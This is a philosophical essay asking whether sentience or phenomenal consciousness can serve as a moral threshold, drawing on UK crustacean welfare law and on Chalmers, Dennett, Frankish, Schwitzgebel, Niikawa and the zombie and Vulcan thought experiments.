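# Sentience and consciousness as a moral threshold: whether they can be defined, and whether they will be discarded

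## What a moral threshold requires of a concept

A moral threshold is a property that separates the beings that matter morally for their own sake from everything else. The usual candidate is sentience or consciousness, meaning that the being feels something or has experiences of some kind. Neither word has an agreed definition. Philosophers dispute whether the physical facts about an animal determine whether it is conscious. Some expect science to drop the concept, as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off.

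Suppose a cook drops a live crab into boiling water. Whether the cook wrongs the crab seems to depend on whether the crab feels it. A post on the killing of shellfish, UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), opens with the same choice for the crayfish: "a sentient animal with feelings to be regarded, or just a large marine woodlouse". (Woodlice are crustaceans as well, so the joke assumes that somebody has settled the matter for woodlice.)

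The British dispute over live boiling also depends on whether crustaceans are sentient. Regulations of 2015 forbid killing an animal in a way that causes it avoidable pain, distress or suffering. In 2022 an Act of Parliament recognised decapods, the crustaceans that include crabs, lobsters and prawns, as sentient. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that the Animal Law Foundation, a charity, then argued that the law now recognised the animals' pain, that more humane methods made the pain avoidable, and that the regulations therefore applied. Ministers had at first expected the Act to change nothing for restaurants, but Defra, the environment ministry, promised guidance "clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method" in its *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025). The journalist Abby Neve's *Welsh Government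 considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* reports that the Welsh Government has since taken the same view.

### Moral status and sentience

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a being as having moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On the standard view, dogs have moral status and cups do not. If we protect a cup because someone drinks from it, or a crab because a fisherman will sell it, we do so for that person's sake. Chalmers says a being has full moral status if it matters as much as an ordinary human and in the same way, and partial moral status if it matters for its own sake to any extent. Partial status would be enough for the cook to wrong the crab, but it would leave open whether killing the crab painlessly for dinner is also wrong.

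Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to smell coffee or have a sore knee. In *Ethics without sentience*, the philosopher François Kammerer contrasts this with the case of a patient under anaesthetic. Surgery may put the patient's brain into states that closely resemble those of pain, but if the patient feels nothing, those states are not phenomenally conscious, and most people will not worry much about them. Chalmers lists several kinds of experience: sensory experience, the experience of thinking and of acting, and affective experience, which feels good or bad, such as pleasure, pain, happiness and sorrow.

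The word "sentience" is less settled, and Chalmers finds three uses of it. Some writers mean phenomenal consciousness in general, some mean only affective consciousness, and some mean a bare capacity to sense and respond, with or without experience. A thermostat might count as sentient in this last sense, and so would any animal with nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damaging heat, acid or cuts. Nociception can occur without pain. The *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of touching a hot stove. The hand starts to pull back before the pain arrives, so the pain cannot cause that movement. A crab that jerks away from a hot surface has likewise shown only nociception.

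Official usage varies between the other two senses. Birch and colleagues define sentience as the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, boredom, warmth and comfort. In 2018, the UK's Animal Welfare Committee had defined it as the capacity to experience pain, distress or harm, which leaves out pleasant feelings. The difference hardly matters for a crab being boiled alive, because both definitions include pain.

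The difference between the broad and affective senses of sentience matters more for sentientism, the view that moral status depends on sentience. Richard Ryder, the animal rights campaigner who named the doctrine, conflated the two senses, and Chalmers separates them into two doctrines. Consciousness sentientism holds that a being has moral status if and only if it has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness. Affective sentientism holds that a being has moral status if and only if it has the capacity for experience that feels good or bad. Both require only a capacity, so a dog keeps its moral status during dreamless sleep. Both also combine two claims that a person could accept separately, that the capacity is sufficient for moral status and that it is necessary.

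Chalmers describes a "philosophical Vulcan", an imaginary being that consciously sees, thinks and pursues projects but never feels pleasure, pain, joy or distress. The Vulcan has moral status on the consciousness version of the threshold but not on the affective version. Such cases are probably rare among real animals, since affect seems to be one of the oldest forms of experience to evolve, and Chalmers expects nearly every conscious animal to have it.

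### What a threshold has to do

Sentientists of either kind need one property to meet three requirements. It must divide beings into those that have it and those that don't. People must have some way to tell which group a given being belongs to. And having the property must be a moral reason to treat a being differently.

These demands are independent. Crabs, for example, belong to the order Decapoda, which means "ten-footed". Feet are easy to count, and the order sorts animals about as cleanly as anything in zoology, but nobody thinks the number of an animal's feet decides whether a cook may boil it.

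Sentience, by contrast, strikes many people as obviously morally important, but its presence is hard to establish. Birch and colleagues assessed decapods against eight criteria, drawing on a survey of more than 300 studies that also covered octopuses and their relatives. They had high or very high confidence that true crabs meet five of the eight: crabs have nociceptors, have brain regions that integrate information from several senses, respond differently to harmful stimuli when given painkillers or anaesthetics, protect themselves flexibly when injured, and learn to associate neutral stimuli with harmful ones. The reviewers graded this as strong evidence of sentience and recommended a ban on boiling crabs alive without effective stunning first, wherever a more humane method is available. They also granted that an animal could conceivably show all these signs and feel nothing. The second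 demand therefore has to be for evidence good enough to act on rather than for proof.

Kammerer says sentience serves here as a "magic bullet", a term he takes from Peter Carruthers, because one property is supposed to confer a special moral status on whatever has it. He also calls it a "black box", because people rely on it without agreeing on what it is or how it confers that status. He compares it to the will of God, which believers agreed they had to obey even though they disagreed widely about what it was and who could know it.

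A legal age limit, by contrast, is sharp because legislators stipulate it. Where the voting age is eighteen, people can vote from their eighteenth birthday, and an official needs only a date of birth to check. The limit presumably stands in for something like mature judgment, which grows slowly and at different rates, so it shuts out some sensible seventeen-year-olds and lets in some foolish adults. Legislators accept those errors to get a rule that officials can apply, and they may lower the age to sixteen without any new evidence about teenagers.

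The legal category of decapods works in much the same way. The reviewers had high confidence that penaeid shrimps, a little-studied group, meet just one of their eight criteria, but they still recommended protecting the whole order. They argued that this was consistent with existing law, which protects all vertebrates on the basis of intensive research on a few laboratory species such as rats. Parliament can choose which animals to protect, but its choice doesn't determine whether a shrimp feels pain. If sentience is what matters, a statute can only approximate the real boundary between animals that are sentient and those that aren't, and whether there is such a boundary is an open question.

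### Four ways a concept can fall short

Critics of sentience as a threshold often call the concept unclear. That complaint covers at least four faults, and a concept can have one without the others.

A concept such as "red" may resist definition in other terms. A dictionary will mention blood or rubies, which amounts to pointing at samples, and a physicist can give a range of wavelengths, which would not tell a person blind from birth what red looks like. People can still sort tomatoes by colour. The difficulty of defining red is separate from the fact that it shades into orange, because a ripe tomato is nowhere near orange and its colour is no easier to define.

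"Bald" is easy to define as having little or no hair on the head. Many men are clearly bald and many clearly are not, but for some men in between, even a competent speaker who can see the scalp has no right answer to give. Philosophers call a concept with such borderline cases vague.

It can also be unclear which of several properties a word names. For example, which mountain is the tallest in the world depends on how height is measured. Everest rises furthest above sea level. Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller from base to summit, though most of it is under water, and the top of Chimborazo in Ecuador is furthest from the centre of the Earth. Each measurement is precise, but people using "tallest" in ordinary talk never had to choose between them. Anyone who insists on a single answer has to choose a measure first.

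A concept can also have a workable definition and apply to nothing. Courts in early modern Europe defined a witch as a person who does harm by magic, through a pact with the devil, and judges sorted people by that definition, with terrible results. No one they sentenced was a witch in that sense, because no one has ever had such powers.

These faults damage a threshold to different degrees. A property that nobody can define may still sort beings perfectly well, though without a definition there is no checklist for deciding whether a crab has it. A vague property sorts most beings but leaves borderline cases. The damage can be worse if "conscious" could name either of two properties, because whole classes of animals might have one and lack the other. If the concept names nothing, no being meets the threshold. Then either nothing has moral status, which hardly anyone will accept, or the threshold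 was the wrong one.

### Missing knowledge and missing facts

"Nobody can say whether crabs are conscious" could mean that we are ignorant of the answer or that the answer is indeterminate. We are ignorant when there is a fact we don't know. For example, the number of crabs in Cardigan Bay at noon yesterday was either odd or even, though nobody will ever know which. A question is indeterminate when no fact settles it. A barber could count and measure every hair on a man whose hair is thinning and still not know whether to call him bald, and on the usual view this is because there is nothing left to find out. (Some philosophers think that even "bald" has an exact cut-off which nobody can detect, so the barber is merely ignorant.) Indeterminacy can come from vagueness, as with baldness, or from competing properties, as with the mountains.

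The uncertainty that Birch and colleagues describe is a lack of evidence. A crab cannot report what it feels, and more than 500 million years of separate evolution have left its brain so unlike a human one that comparing anatomy reveals little. When they express low confidence that an animal meets a criterion, they mean that the evidence is thin, and they warn against reading this as a sign that the animal fails. Further studies could change the grade, and officials can act before those studies are done. In 1992 the chairman of the Animal Procedures Committee, which advised the British government, found the evidence on octopuses and their relatives too weak for any certainty and recommended giving the common octopus the benefit of the doubt. That advice makes good sense if the octopus either feels pain or does not. If no fact settles the question, more experiments will not settle it, and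 it is much less clear what the doubt would be about.

A scientific explanation may reduce or eliminate what a concept was meant to name. Reduction shows that something real consists in something more basic. Water, for example, turned out to consist in H2O, but it still exists. Elimination concludes that the thing does not exist, as when historians explain witch trials without supposing that there were any witches. Eliminativists about a concept may argue only that it names nothing definite enough to be worth keeping.

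Materialism, the view that minds are nothing more than physical processes, leaves open whether phenomenal consciousness exists. Kammerer, himself a materialist, describes two options. A materialist can hold that phenomenal consciousness is real and consists in some physical process, perhaps the broadcasting of information across the brain or a particular pattern of neural activity. Or they can hold that nothing physical could be phenomenal consciousness and that it therefore only seems to exist, a position called strong illusionism. On the first view, a crab that undergoes the right process really feels pain. On the second, neither crabs nor humans have ever had a phenomenally conscious pain, so if boiling a crab is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason. Kammerer doubts that sentience keeps its special moral importance even on the first view, but that is a separate claim, because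 consciousness could be a real physical process and still matter less than people thought.

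## Attempts to define phenomenal consciousness

Two materialists may disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness exists only because they mean different things by it. The term is usually explained with the phrase "something it is like", which the philosopher Thomas Nagel popularized in a 1974 essay on bats. Nagel held that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. A zoologist could learn exactly how bats find their way by making cries and listening for the echoes, and still not know what this is like for the bat.

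### "Something it is like"

When Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, he meant how things are for the bat itself, not what they resemble, as when people say that frogs' legs are like chicken. *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness* (Niikawa, 2021) uses a more exact version by the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, on which a mental state is phenomenally conscious if and only if it is part of the nature of the state that its subject feels some way in virtue of being in it. A headache meets this definition, but an unconscious wish to do something wrong does not, even if it sometimes makes a person feel sick, because the same wish can occur without the nausea.

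The definition relies on the word "feels". Anyone who asks what that means will probably be told "experiences", then "is aware of", and soon "there is something it is like" again. These near-synonyms also have uses that don't involve feeling. An employer who asks for ten years' experience is not asking about sensations, and a woman in dreamless sleep is still aware, in one sense, that her rent is due. The philosopher Pete Mandik objects that attempts to define "phenomenal" only lead from one synonym to the next. The illusionist Frankish, in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), has some sympathy with this objection but thinks it overstated. Jacy Reese Anthis goes further and argues from the vagueness of such definitions that consciousness, as people usually conceive it, does not exist.

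Philosophers disagree about whether Nagel's phrase is ordinary English or jargon. If it is jargon, Niikawa points out, it is empty until someone supplies a technical account of it, and then the technical account is the real definition. If it is ordinary English, speakers already understand it. The circle is then no worse than the circles in any dictionary, which trouble only a reader who knows none of the words. He prefers the ordinary reading, and it is the more plausible one, since people who have never opened a philosophy book can tell a friend what it was like to break a leg. (They can also ask what joining the euro would be like for the British economy, which presumably feels nothing, so even the ordinary phrase needs the right context.)

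In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) says most philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness give it two components: a state that it is like something for the subject to be in, and the subject's awareness of that state and knowledge of what it is like. He argues that the four realist accounts he examines are all incoherent. Even someone who rejects that conclusion has to decide whether the definition should include the second component. If it does, an animal that feels pain but is not aware of feeling it is not phenomenally conscious.

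### Access consciousness

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from what he called access consciousness. A state is access conscious, roughly, if its content is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. A driver who sees a red light can brake, mention the light to a passenger and work out that they will be late, so the driver has access to the information that the light is red. Block illustrated the difference with a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a drill has been pounding outside for some time. He suggested that the person heard the drill all along but had full access to the noise only at noon. Someone who thinks consciousness is only access will reply that the person didn't consciously hear the drill until noon, and the example doesn't rule that out.

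Access consciousness is defined functionally, by what it does, just as a heart is defined as the organ that pumps blood. Such definitions are precise and easy to investigate. If "conscious" meant "access conscious", researchers could ask whether information about the hot water reaches the systems a crab uses to weigh one action against another. The answer would be difficult to establish, but this would be an ordinary question about crab brains.

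The objection to defining consciousness by what a system does is that the definition leaves out what people were asking about. The philosopher Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, describes a machine that could replace a winery's human tasters. Somebody pours wine into a funnel, sensors analyse it, and the machine prints a verdict such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". The machine might be more accurate and consistent than any human taster, but many people will still feel sure that it doesn't taste the wine as they do. Dennett uses the example to bring out this intuition, which he then tries to undermine.

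A more cautious objection to functional definitions does not depend on intuitions about machines. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel notes that researchers disagree about what phenomenal consciousness does, if it does anything. A functional definition would settle that dispute by stipulation. Consciousness may turn out to be a function, but he thinks this should take some work to establish and shouldn't follow immediately from the meaning of the word.

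*Phenomenal consciousness so-called* argues that many of the problems Block and Chalmers find in phenomenal consciousness come from obscurities in the term. It separates an epistemic sense of the term, which concerns knowledge, from a non-epistemic one, and concludes that the states people call phenomenally conscious are "a ragtag lot" of differing complexity. If so, Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness contrasts one fairly clear concept with a mixed collection of states.

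### Qualia and Dennett's coffee tasters

Some philosophers have tried to define phenomenal consciousness more precisely by listing special properties that experience is supposed to have. They use the word "qualia" for the ways things seem to us, such as the look of a glass of milk at sunset. Dennett finds four properties in the traditional account. Qualia are ineffable, because nobody can fully describe one to a person who has not had it. They are intrinsic, because they do not depend on their relations to anything else, including how the person who has them reacts. They are private, because no outside test can reveal them. They are also directly apprehended, because the person who has them does not need to infer them from evidence.

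Dennett attacks this list with a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn. Both loved Maxwell House coffee when they joined the firm about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says the coffee tastes the same, but he no longer likes that taste because he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says his standards are unchanged, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee tastes different.

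Either man could be mistaken. The taste may have drifted so slowly that Chase never noticed. Sanborn's standards may have shifted while his memory misled him, as when an adult revisits a childhood classroom and finds the desks smaller than he remembers. Blind tastings would help test their claims. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee he drank a few minutes ago, we should not trust his memory of one he drank six years ago. But if blind tastings are better evidence than his own conviction about whether his qualia have changed, he does not apprehend directly whether they have.

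Even good physiological evidence might not settle whether a person's qualia have changed. Suppose a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and he adapts until he speaks and behaves exactly as he did before. Sugar may taste sweet to him again, or it may still taste salty while his memory of how it used to taste has changed to match. Chase cannot tell which has happened, and a physiologist could trace every step from tongue to speech and still not know, because the physiology would not show at which step the quale appears.

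Chase could give a different account. When he tells his wife that the coffee tastes the same but he dislikes it, she answers that the dislike itself changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might agree with her, saying that nobody comes to like the taste of the first sip, because beer that still tasted like that would still be unpleasant. But if liking or disliking a taste is part of what the taste is, tastes depend on the drinker's reactions and are not intrinsic. Dennett thinks that Chase has to choose between these two accounts, and that the everyday idea of "that taste" gives him no basis for choosing. He concludes that "there simply are no qualia at all". He compares them to élan vital, the life force that biologists no longer believe in, a name that someone could use for DNA, though it would be foolish to do so.

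The argument is strongest against claims about how a person's experience has changed. Chase could still say that he knows how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett asks what the point of saying so is if it doesn't help us decide which story is true. That is a fair objection to using qualia to explain Chase's history, but it doesn't show that the coffee tastes of nothing to him. Dennett grants that conscious experience is real and has properties. That may be enough for a moral threshold, because boiling could hurt a crab even if its pain were neither ineffable nor private.

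Some of Dennett's critics say that they never meant anything so ambitious by "qualia". Sydney Shoemaker defines qualia as the qualitative or phenomenal features by which experiences resemble and differ from each other. Dennett replies that this definition depends on what "phenomenal" means. Some of his visual states tend to make him think about going to bed, and he can notice this by introspection, but he asks whether this tendency is a phenomenal feature. He suspects that any answer will bring back the properties on the traditional list.

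### Definition by example

Schwitzgebel tries to define phenomenal consciousness without that list. He argues that we cannot break the concept into simpler ones, as we can when we define a rectangle as a four-sided figure with right angles, or at least that any proposed breakdown is too controversial to start from. He therefore defines it by example. Someone might explain "furniture" by saying that it includes tables, chairs, desks and lamps but not pictures, doors, sinks or toys. A listener will then probably count a dresser as furniture but not a ballpoint pen, even without being able to define the word.

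His positive examples are:

- sensory experiences, such as seeing black text on a page, hearing a computer fan or having a headache;
- images that a person calls up at will, such as a picture of the Eiffel Tower or the tune of "Happy Birthday";
- vivid emotions, such as sudden fear after a near-accident on the road;
- conscious thoughts and desires, such as a craving for dessert;
- dreams;
- the same kinds of experience in other people.

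His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut and the release of growth hormone. Some are mental, such as a person's readiness to answer "twenty-four" before anyone has asked for six times four, or a standing plan to stop for lunch. He also includes an image that an experimenter shows for a few milliseconds and then masks, which can influence a person's later behaviour without any visual experience of it. Phenomenal consciousness is then "the most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. Folk psychology is people's everyday, untrained understanding of minds.

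Definition by example works only if the examples are varied, include near misses, and lead people to a single obvious category. Schwitzgebel shows his eight-year-old daughter what "rectangle" means by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right. She could in principle conclude that the word means a rectangular thing on the left, and he relies on her not doing so. A perverse reader could likewise take "phenomenally conscious" to mean conscious and within thirty miles of the Earth's surface. The definition would also fail if the positive examples were a hodgepodge with nothing important in common.

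Schwitzgebel adds a "wonderfulness condition", which requires that the definition leave us able to wonder, at least briefly, how consciousness relates to brain processes, or whether a person can be conscious of something without attending to it. He leaves the feeling of one's feet in one's shoes off his list of examples, because researchers disagree about whether people have that feeling when they aren't thinking about their feet. The doubt need not last. A student can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis before doing the algebra, which shows that it never does, because the expression equals (x − 1)² + 1 and so is never less than 1.

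Schwitzgebel says that because his definition relies on examples, it does not commit anyone to the view that experience is ineffable, intrinsic, private or beyond physical explanation. In the same way, a person can learn the word "pink" from cherry blossom, ham and a pink shirt without any theory of colour. His best guess is that none of these properties belongs to all experience.

Schwitzgebel's definition by example assumes that people have one obvious category that fits the examples, and that this category is not empty. Neither assumption is a theory of consciousness, but a critic can dispute both. If *Phenomenal consciousness so-called* is right that the states are a miscellaneous collection, the second may be false. Panpsychists, who believe consciousness is everywhere in nature, may dispute some of the negative examples. Schwitzgebel thinks the definition could still work in that case,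 because it could pick out the feature that people wrongly assumed those examples lacked.

### Frankish's reply

Schwitzgebel was answering a challenge from Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), which compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If psychics can only make people believe they have this power, it is misleading to call psychokinesis real. Similarly, a brain state might have purely physical properties that lead a person to judge wrongly that it has a special qualitative feel. Frankish calls these properties quasi-phenomenal. He challenges materialists who believe in phenomenal consciousness to describe something that is more than quasi-phenomenal but still has a physical explanation.

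Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, argues that materialists cannot define phenomenal consciousness by weakening the classic concept of qualia. Classic qualia are properties of experience that are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective. Many materialists reject these but still hold that experience has a feel, which Frankish calls diet qualia. He also defines zero qualia, the quasi-phenomenal properties that lead us to believe we have classic qualia. If a feel is only whatever produces that belief, diet qualia are the same as zero qualia. If it is something more, materialists have to say what, and Frankish thinks any answer will bring back the classic properties.

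Schwitzgebel replies that zero qualia fail the wonderfulness condition. We can wonder whether a snail is conscious even though it presumably makes no judgments about its experiences. If being conscious meant having a state that disposes one to make such judgments, the definition would settle the question without any study of snails.

Frankish accepts the definition but denies that it meets his challenge. Illusionists agree that people have pains, dreams and visual experiences, and they can accept that these states share a feature. They think this feature is a tendency to make us judge that the states have phenomenal properties. He says the definition is compatible with this view, so it is not "substantive" enough to be what realists defend. He still credits Schwitzgebel with a neutral description of what a theory of consciousness has to explain, which both sides can adopt.

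Schwitzgebel has shown that people can pick out a subject without first accepting a theory of it, and Frankish has shown that picking it out does not refute illusionism. But it would be odd to require a definition to do that. If the definition alone ruled out one of the main theories, it would no longer be neutral, and illusionists would have good reason to reject it.

### What illusionists and realists disagree about

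Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, notes that some people take illusionists to deny consciousness itself. If they did, it would be hard to understand how a sane philosopher with a headache could be an illusionist. Niikawa therefore asks, for each possible definition of phenomenal consciousness, whether anyone can reasonably doubt that something fits it. He starts with Stoljar's definition, which requires that there be some way the subject feels, and adds conditions one at a time.

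Two of the conditions come from thought experiments. In one, we imagine a zombie, a creature that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience. In another, Mary, a scientist who knows every scientific fact about colour but has never seen any, sees colour for the first time and seems to learn something new. These thought experiments might show that experience is different from anything physical or functional, or only that it seems to be.

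| What the definition adds to "some way the subject feels" | Can anyone reasonably doubt that it exists, according to Niikawa? |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | No |
| The subject can pick out the feeling by attending to it | No |
| The feeling seems different from anything physical or functional | No |
| The feeling really is different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| The feeling includes colours, tastes and smells as we experience them | No |
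| The feeling is ineffable, intrinsic or private | Yes |
| If we seem to feel something, we do feel something | Depends mainly on whether the definition also makes the feeling non-physical |

Niikawa finds that realists and illusionists disagree about whether the existence of phenomenal consciousness can reasonably be doubted only because they disagree about what its definition should include. Realists use a definition that everyone agrees something satisfies. Illusionists add the condition that experience is not physical or functional, and then deny that anything satisfies the definition. He concludes that the dispute is fundamentally about terminology. It still matters, because researchers have to choose a definition, and they may weigh the term's history, its usefulness and its fit with the ordinary concept.

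This explains much of why the two sides baffle each other, but it may be too simple. Frankish denies that experiences have any qualitative properties, "whether physical or non-physical". Niikawa could answer that, for Frankish, no physical property could count as qualitative. But that is the claim of the diet qualia argument, and it is rejected by materialists who say that pain is a brain process and really does feel bad. They seem to disagree with Frankish about whether a physical state can have a genuine feel, as well as about how to use a word.

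### Water and the garden snail

People could name water long before they could define it. They used the word for the stuff in rivers, rain and wells. "Clear, drinkable liquid" would have been a poor definition, since it leaves out sea water and includes other drinks. Many learned people thought water was an element, but in the 1780s chemists showed that it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Those who had thought it was an element had still been talking about water, and had been wrong about it. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that speakers use such words for certain samples and for anything else of the same kind, whatever that kind turns out to be.

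The discovery also settled cases that the samples had left open. Alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". Chemists now had a reason to count steam as water and exclude the acid, even though the acid looks much more like a river. If "phenomenally conscious" works in the same way, a person who believes that pain is non-physical and one who believes it is a brain process can both be talking about pain, because they can point to the same headaches while disagreeing about what headaches are.

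The garden snail is a harder case. It has about 60,000 neurons in its central nervous system and can learn some simple associations, but it is unclear whether it feels anything when someone touches its eyestalk. Schwitzgebel points out that the snail would be conscious by definition if "phenomenally conscious" meant "sensitive to stimuli", and would not be if it meant "able to report one's states through sophisticated introspection". He means neither, so his definition leaves the question open.

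Chemists could apply what they learned from samples of water to any other liquid, but nobody has yet identified what examples of consciousness share in a way that would allow the same with snails. Human headaches and dreams occur in living bodies with large brains, and people can usually remember and describe them. A snail shares some of these features and lacks others, and researchers disagree about which one matters. A theory built on human cases can therefore be extended to snails only by assuming which human features are essential. For this reason, Schwitzgebel argues in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* that theories of consciousness inevitably beg the question when we apply them to an animal so different from us. The theories also rely partly on the introspection and verbal reports of a single species. He thinks "yes", "no" and "neither" all remain plausible answers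 to the title's question after we apply them.

It is also unclear what determines which things a name covers beyond its original samples. Niikawa imagines two people who see a koala for the first time and name its kind the "hug devil". Which other animals the name covers might depend on the koala's biology or on the namers' ability to recognise a hug devil. He leaves open which of these applies to words for experiences. If what "conscious" covers depends on the underlying nature of experience, there may be a fact about the snail that nobody knows how to discover. If it depends on human powers of recognition, people who have studied the snail for years and still can't say whether it is conscious may not be missing any fact.

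## Sentience as a criterion used without an agreed definition

Campaigners and philosophers relied on sentience in arguments about animals long before anyone tried to define phenomenal consciousness. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham asked of animals, "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer followed him in *Animal Liberation* (1975), calling the capacity for suffering and enjoyment a prerequisite for having interests. On Singer's view, a boy who kicks a stone along a road doesn't harm its interests because it has none, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer.

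Bentham and Singer were both talking about experience that feels good or bad. Richard Ryder, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, wrote more broadly of a concern for "all sentients". He said he could equally have called his view "consciousism", but that was "even more horrible as a word". None of these arguments depended on a theory of suffering, because anyone who had felt pain knew enough to follow them.

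### Why pain seems to need no argument

Kammerer attributes the appeal of sentience as a moral criterion to how obviously bad pain seems. People have changed their minds about many moral questions. Most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery, and Kant thought masturbation was very bad in itself. But it is hard to imagine someone with a toothache discovering that they were wrong to think it bad. It seems that we can know a pain is bad just by attending to it, and can then see that the same feeling is bad for anyone else who has it. Kammerer goes on to argue that this appearance is probably misleading.

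People's reactions to surgery show how much weight they put on feeling. A cut does the same damage whether or not the patient is anaesthetised, but most people are horrified only if the patient can feel it.

This case supports the claim that felt pain matters, which both versions of sentientism accept. It can't show which version is right, because pain is both conscious and unpleasant. It also compares two states rather than two kinds of being. The sleeping patient feels nothing but still has moral status, so the surgeon may not take out a healthy kidney to sell. Philosophers have had to imagine a being that could never feel anything to find out whether it would matter.

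### Five zombies and a chicken

Chalmers imagines having to choose whether a runaway trolley hits one conscious human or five zombies, which function like people but have no experiences. Many people would save the human. Chalmers would too, and he is even surer when there is only one zombie. He finds his intuitions "quite unclear" when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies.

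Saving the human rather than one zombie suggests only that consciousness counts for something, and saving the human rather than five suggests that zombies lack full moral status. Consciousness sentientism makes the stronger claim that zombies have no moral status at all, and only the choice between a chicken and a planet of zombies tests that claim. If each zombie mattered even slightly, a planet of them should outweigh a chicken. This view therefore depends most on the case that Chalmers is least sure about, and he reports that other people's answers to it are widely divided.

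In practice Chalmers would kill the chicken to spare the zombies, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a conscious chicken, a planet of eight billion zombies has the expected moral weight of eight million chickens. This gives someone who doubts that zombies matter a good reason to spare them, but it is not evidence of whether they do. Chalmers also allows that intelligence or agency might give zombies some moral status without consciousness, and he compares this to the view that trees matter in their own right.

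The philosopher Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, explains the hesitation differently. He distinguishes moral status from moral significance, which a thing can have because of its effects on others. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for one's own convenience, even though the forest feels nothing, and he suggests destroying a planet of zombies might be monstrous too if conscious beings valued it highly enough. Chalmers asks readers to ignore the zombies' usefulness to anyone else, but it is hard to know whether readers can do this when they picture a whole planet of people going about their business.

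Shelly Kagan thinks a being can matter without having any experiences. He imagines a scientist about to cut open a robot child to see how it works, while its robot mother pleads for its life. Kagan stipulates that the robots are not sentient, and says he has "no doubt whatsoever" that killing the child would be wrong. Uriah Kriegel replies that words such as "desperately" and "angry" suggest feelings that the robots by definition lack, and that nobody can harm "a collection of metal plates" by rearranging it. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, Shepherd (2024) quotes both judgments and then looks for explanations that might support either, since repeating the judgments will persuade nobody. Kriegel's complaint about the wording is fair, but it also applies to zombies, because anyone told to imagine five people on a track will find it difficult to imagine that they have no experiences.

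### Killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive

Chalmers argues against affective sentientism using his Vulcan, a being that is conscious but never feels anything good or bad. He thinks we should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and that killing one to save an hour's drive would be "monstrous". He is much more confident about this than about zombies. He would not want to become a Vulcan, since its experience is so impoverished, but one can think that about a life and still think it wrong to end it.

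No known human is a Vulcan. The nearest example Chalmers gives is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of positive experiences, so she meets at most half the definition.

Chalmers supports his judgment with an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If such a person matters about as much as anyone else, it seems odd that removing the last trace of feeling would make an enormous moral difference. If the person matters only a fraction as much, then presumably real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he also finds monstrous.

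Smithies suspects that people who sympathise with Vulcans are not really imagining Vulcans, because they may remove bodily pleasure but leave intellectual pleasure. He borrows the example of an injured motorcyclist who is numb all over from an anaesthetic but still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not be pleased about that or anything else, since it would have no emotions and feel no desire. Smithies admits that killing a Vulcan still strikes him as wrong, but he thinks it seems wrong for the same reason that destroying a rainforest does. Chalmers answers that killing the Vulcan seems just as bad even if we stipulate that its death affects nobody else.

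Much of their disagreement is about whether a being without feelings can have anything at stake. Smithies starts from the "resonance constraint", Peter Railton's idea that what is good for a person must be something the person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". He adapts it to claim that a being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act. He then argues that these attitudes can give reasons only by disposing the being to feel pleasure or displeasure. A Vulcan has no such dispositions and therefore no welfare, and Smithies assumes that a being without welfare has no moral status.

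The claim that reasons depend on feelings is the most disputed step. According to Chalmers, Smithies defends it with Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds, though he wants neither news nor music. Radioman seems to have no good reason to do this. Chalmers replies that, unlike Radioman, a Vulcan who works to advance science judges that science is important. He adds that neuroscientists have found separate brain systems for wanting and liking, and argue that each can occur without the other. Smithies holds that a judgment of importance can only pass on reasons that come from somewhere else. Chalmers thinks the same objection would undermine mathematics, where people also have to start from beliefs or intuitions that they do not derive from earlier ones.

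A Vulcan does differ from Radioman, but Shepherd stresses that a zombie could also judge that science is important and work to advance it. He finds it "somewhat compelling" that killing a Vulcan would be wrong. He also has some sympathy with David DeGrazia, who describes angels that are conscious, feel nothing and do what is right because it is right. DeGrazia thinks nothing is at stake for the angels, in which case they may matter no more than a supercomputer that people can switch off. But if the Vulcan matters because of its goals and values, Shepherd sees no good reason to exclude zombies that share them. People who give up affective sentientism because of Vulcans may therefore find it hard to settle on consciousness sentientism. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) similarly argues that autonomy can give moral status to a being that has no welfare, although he grants that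 on some plausible views only a conscious being can be autonomous.

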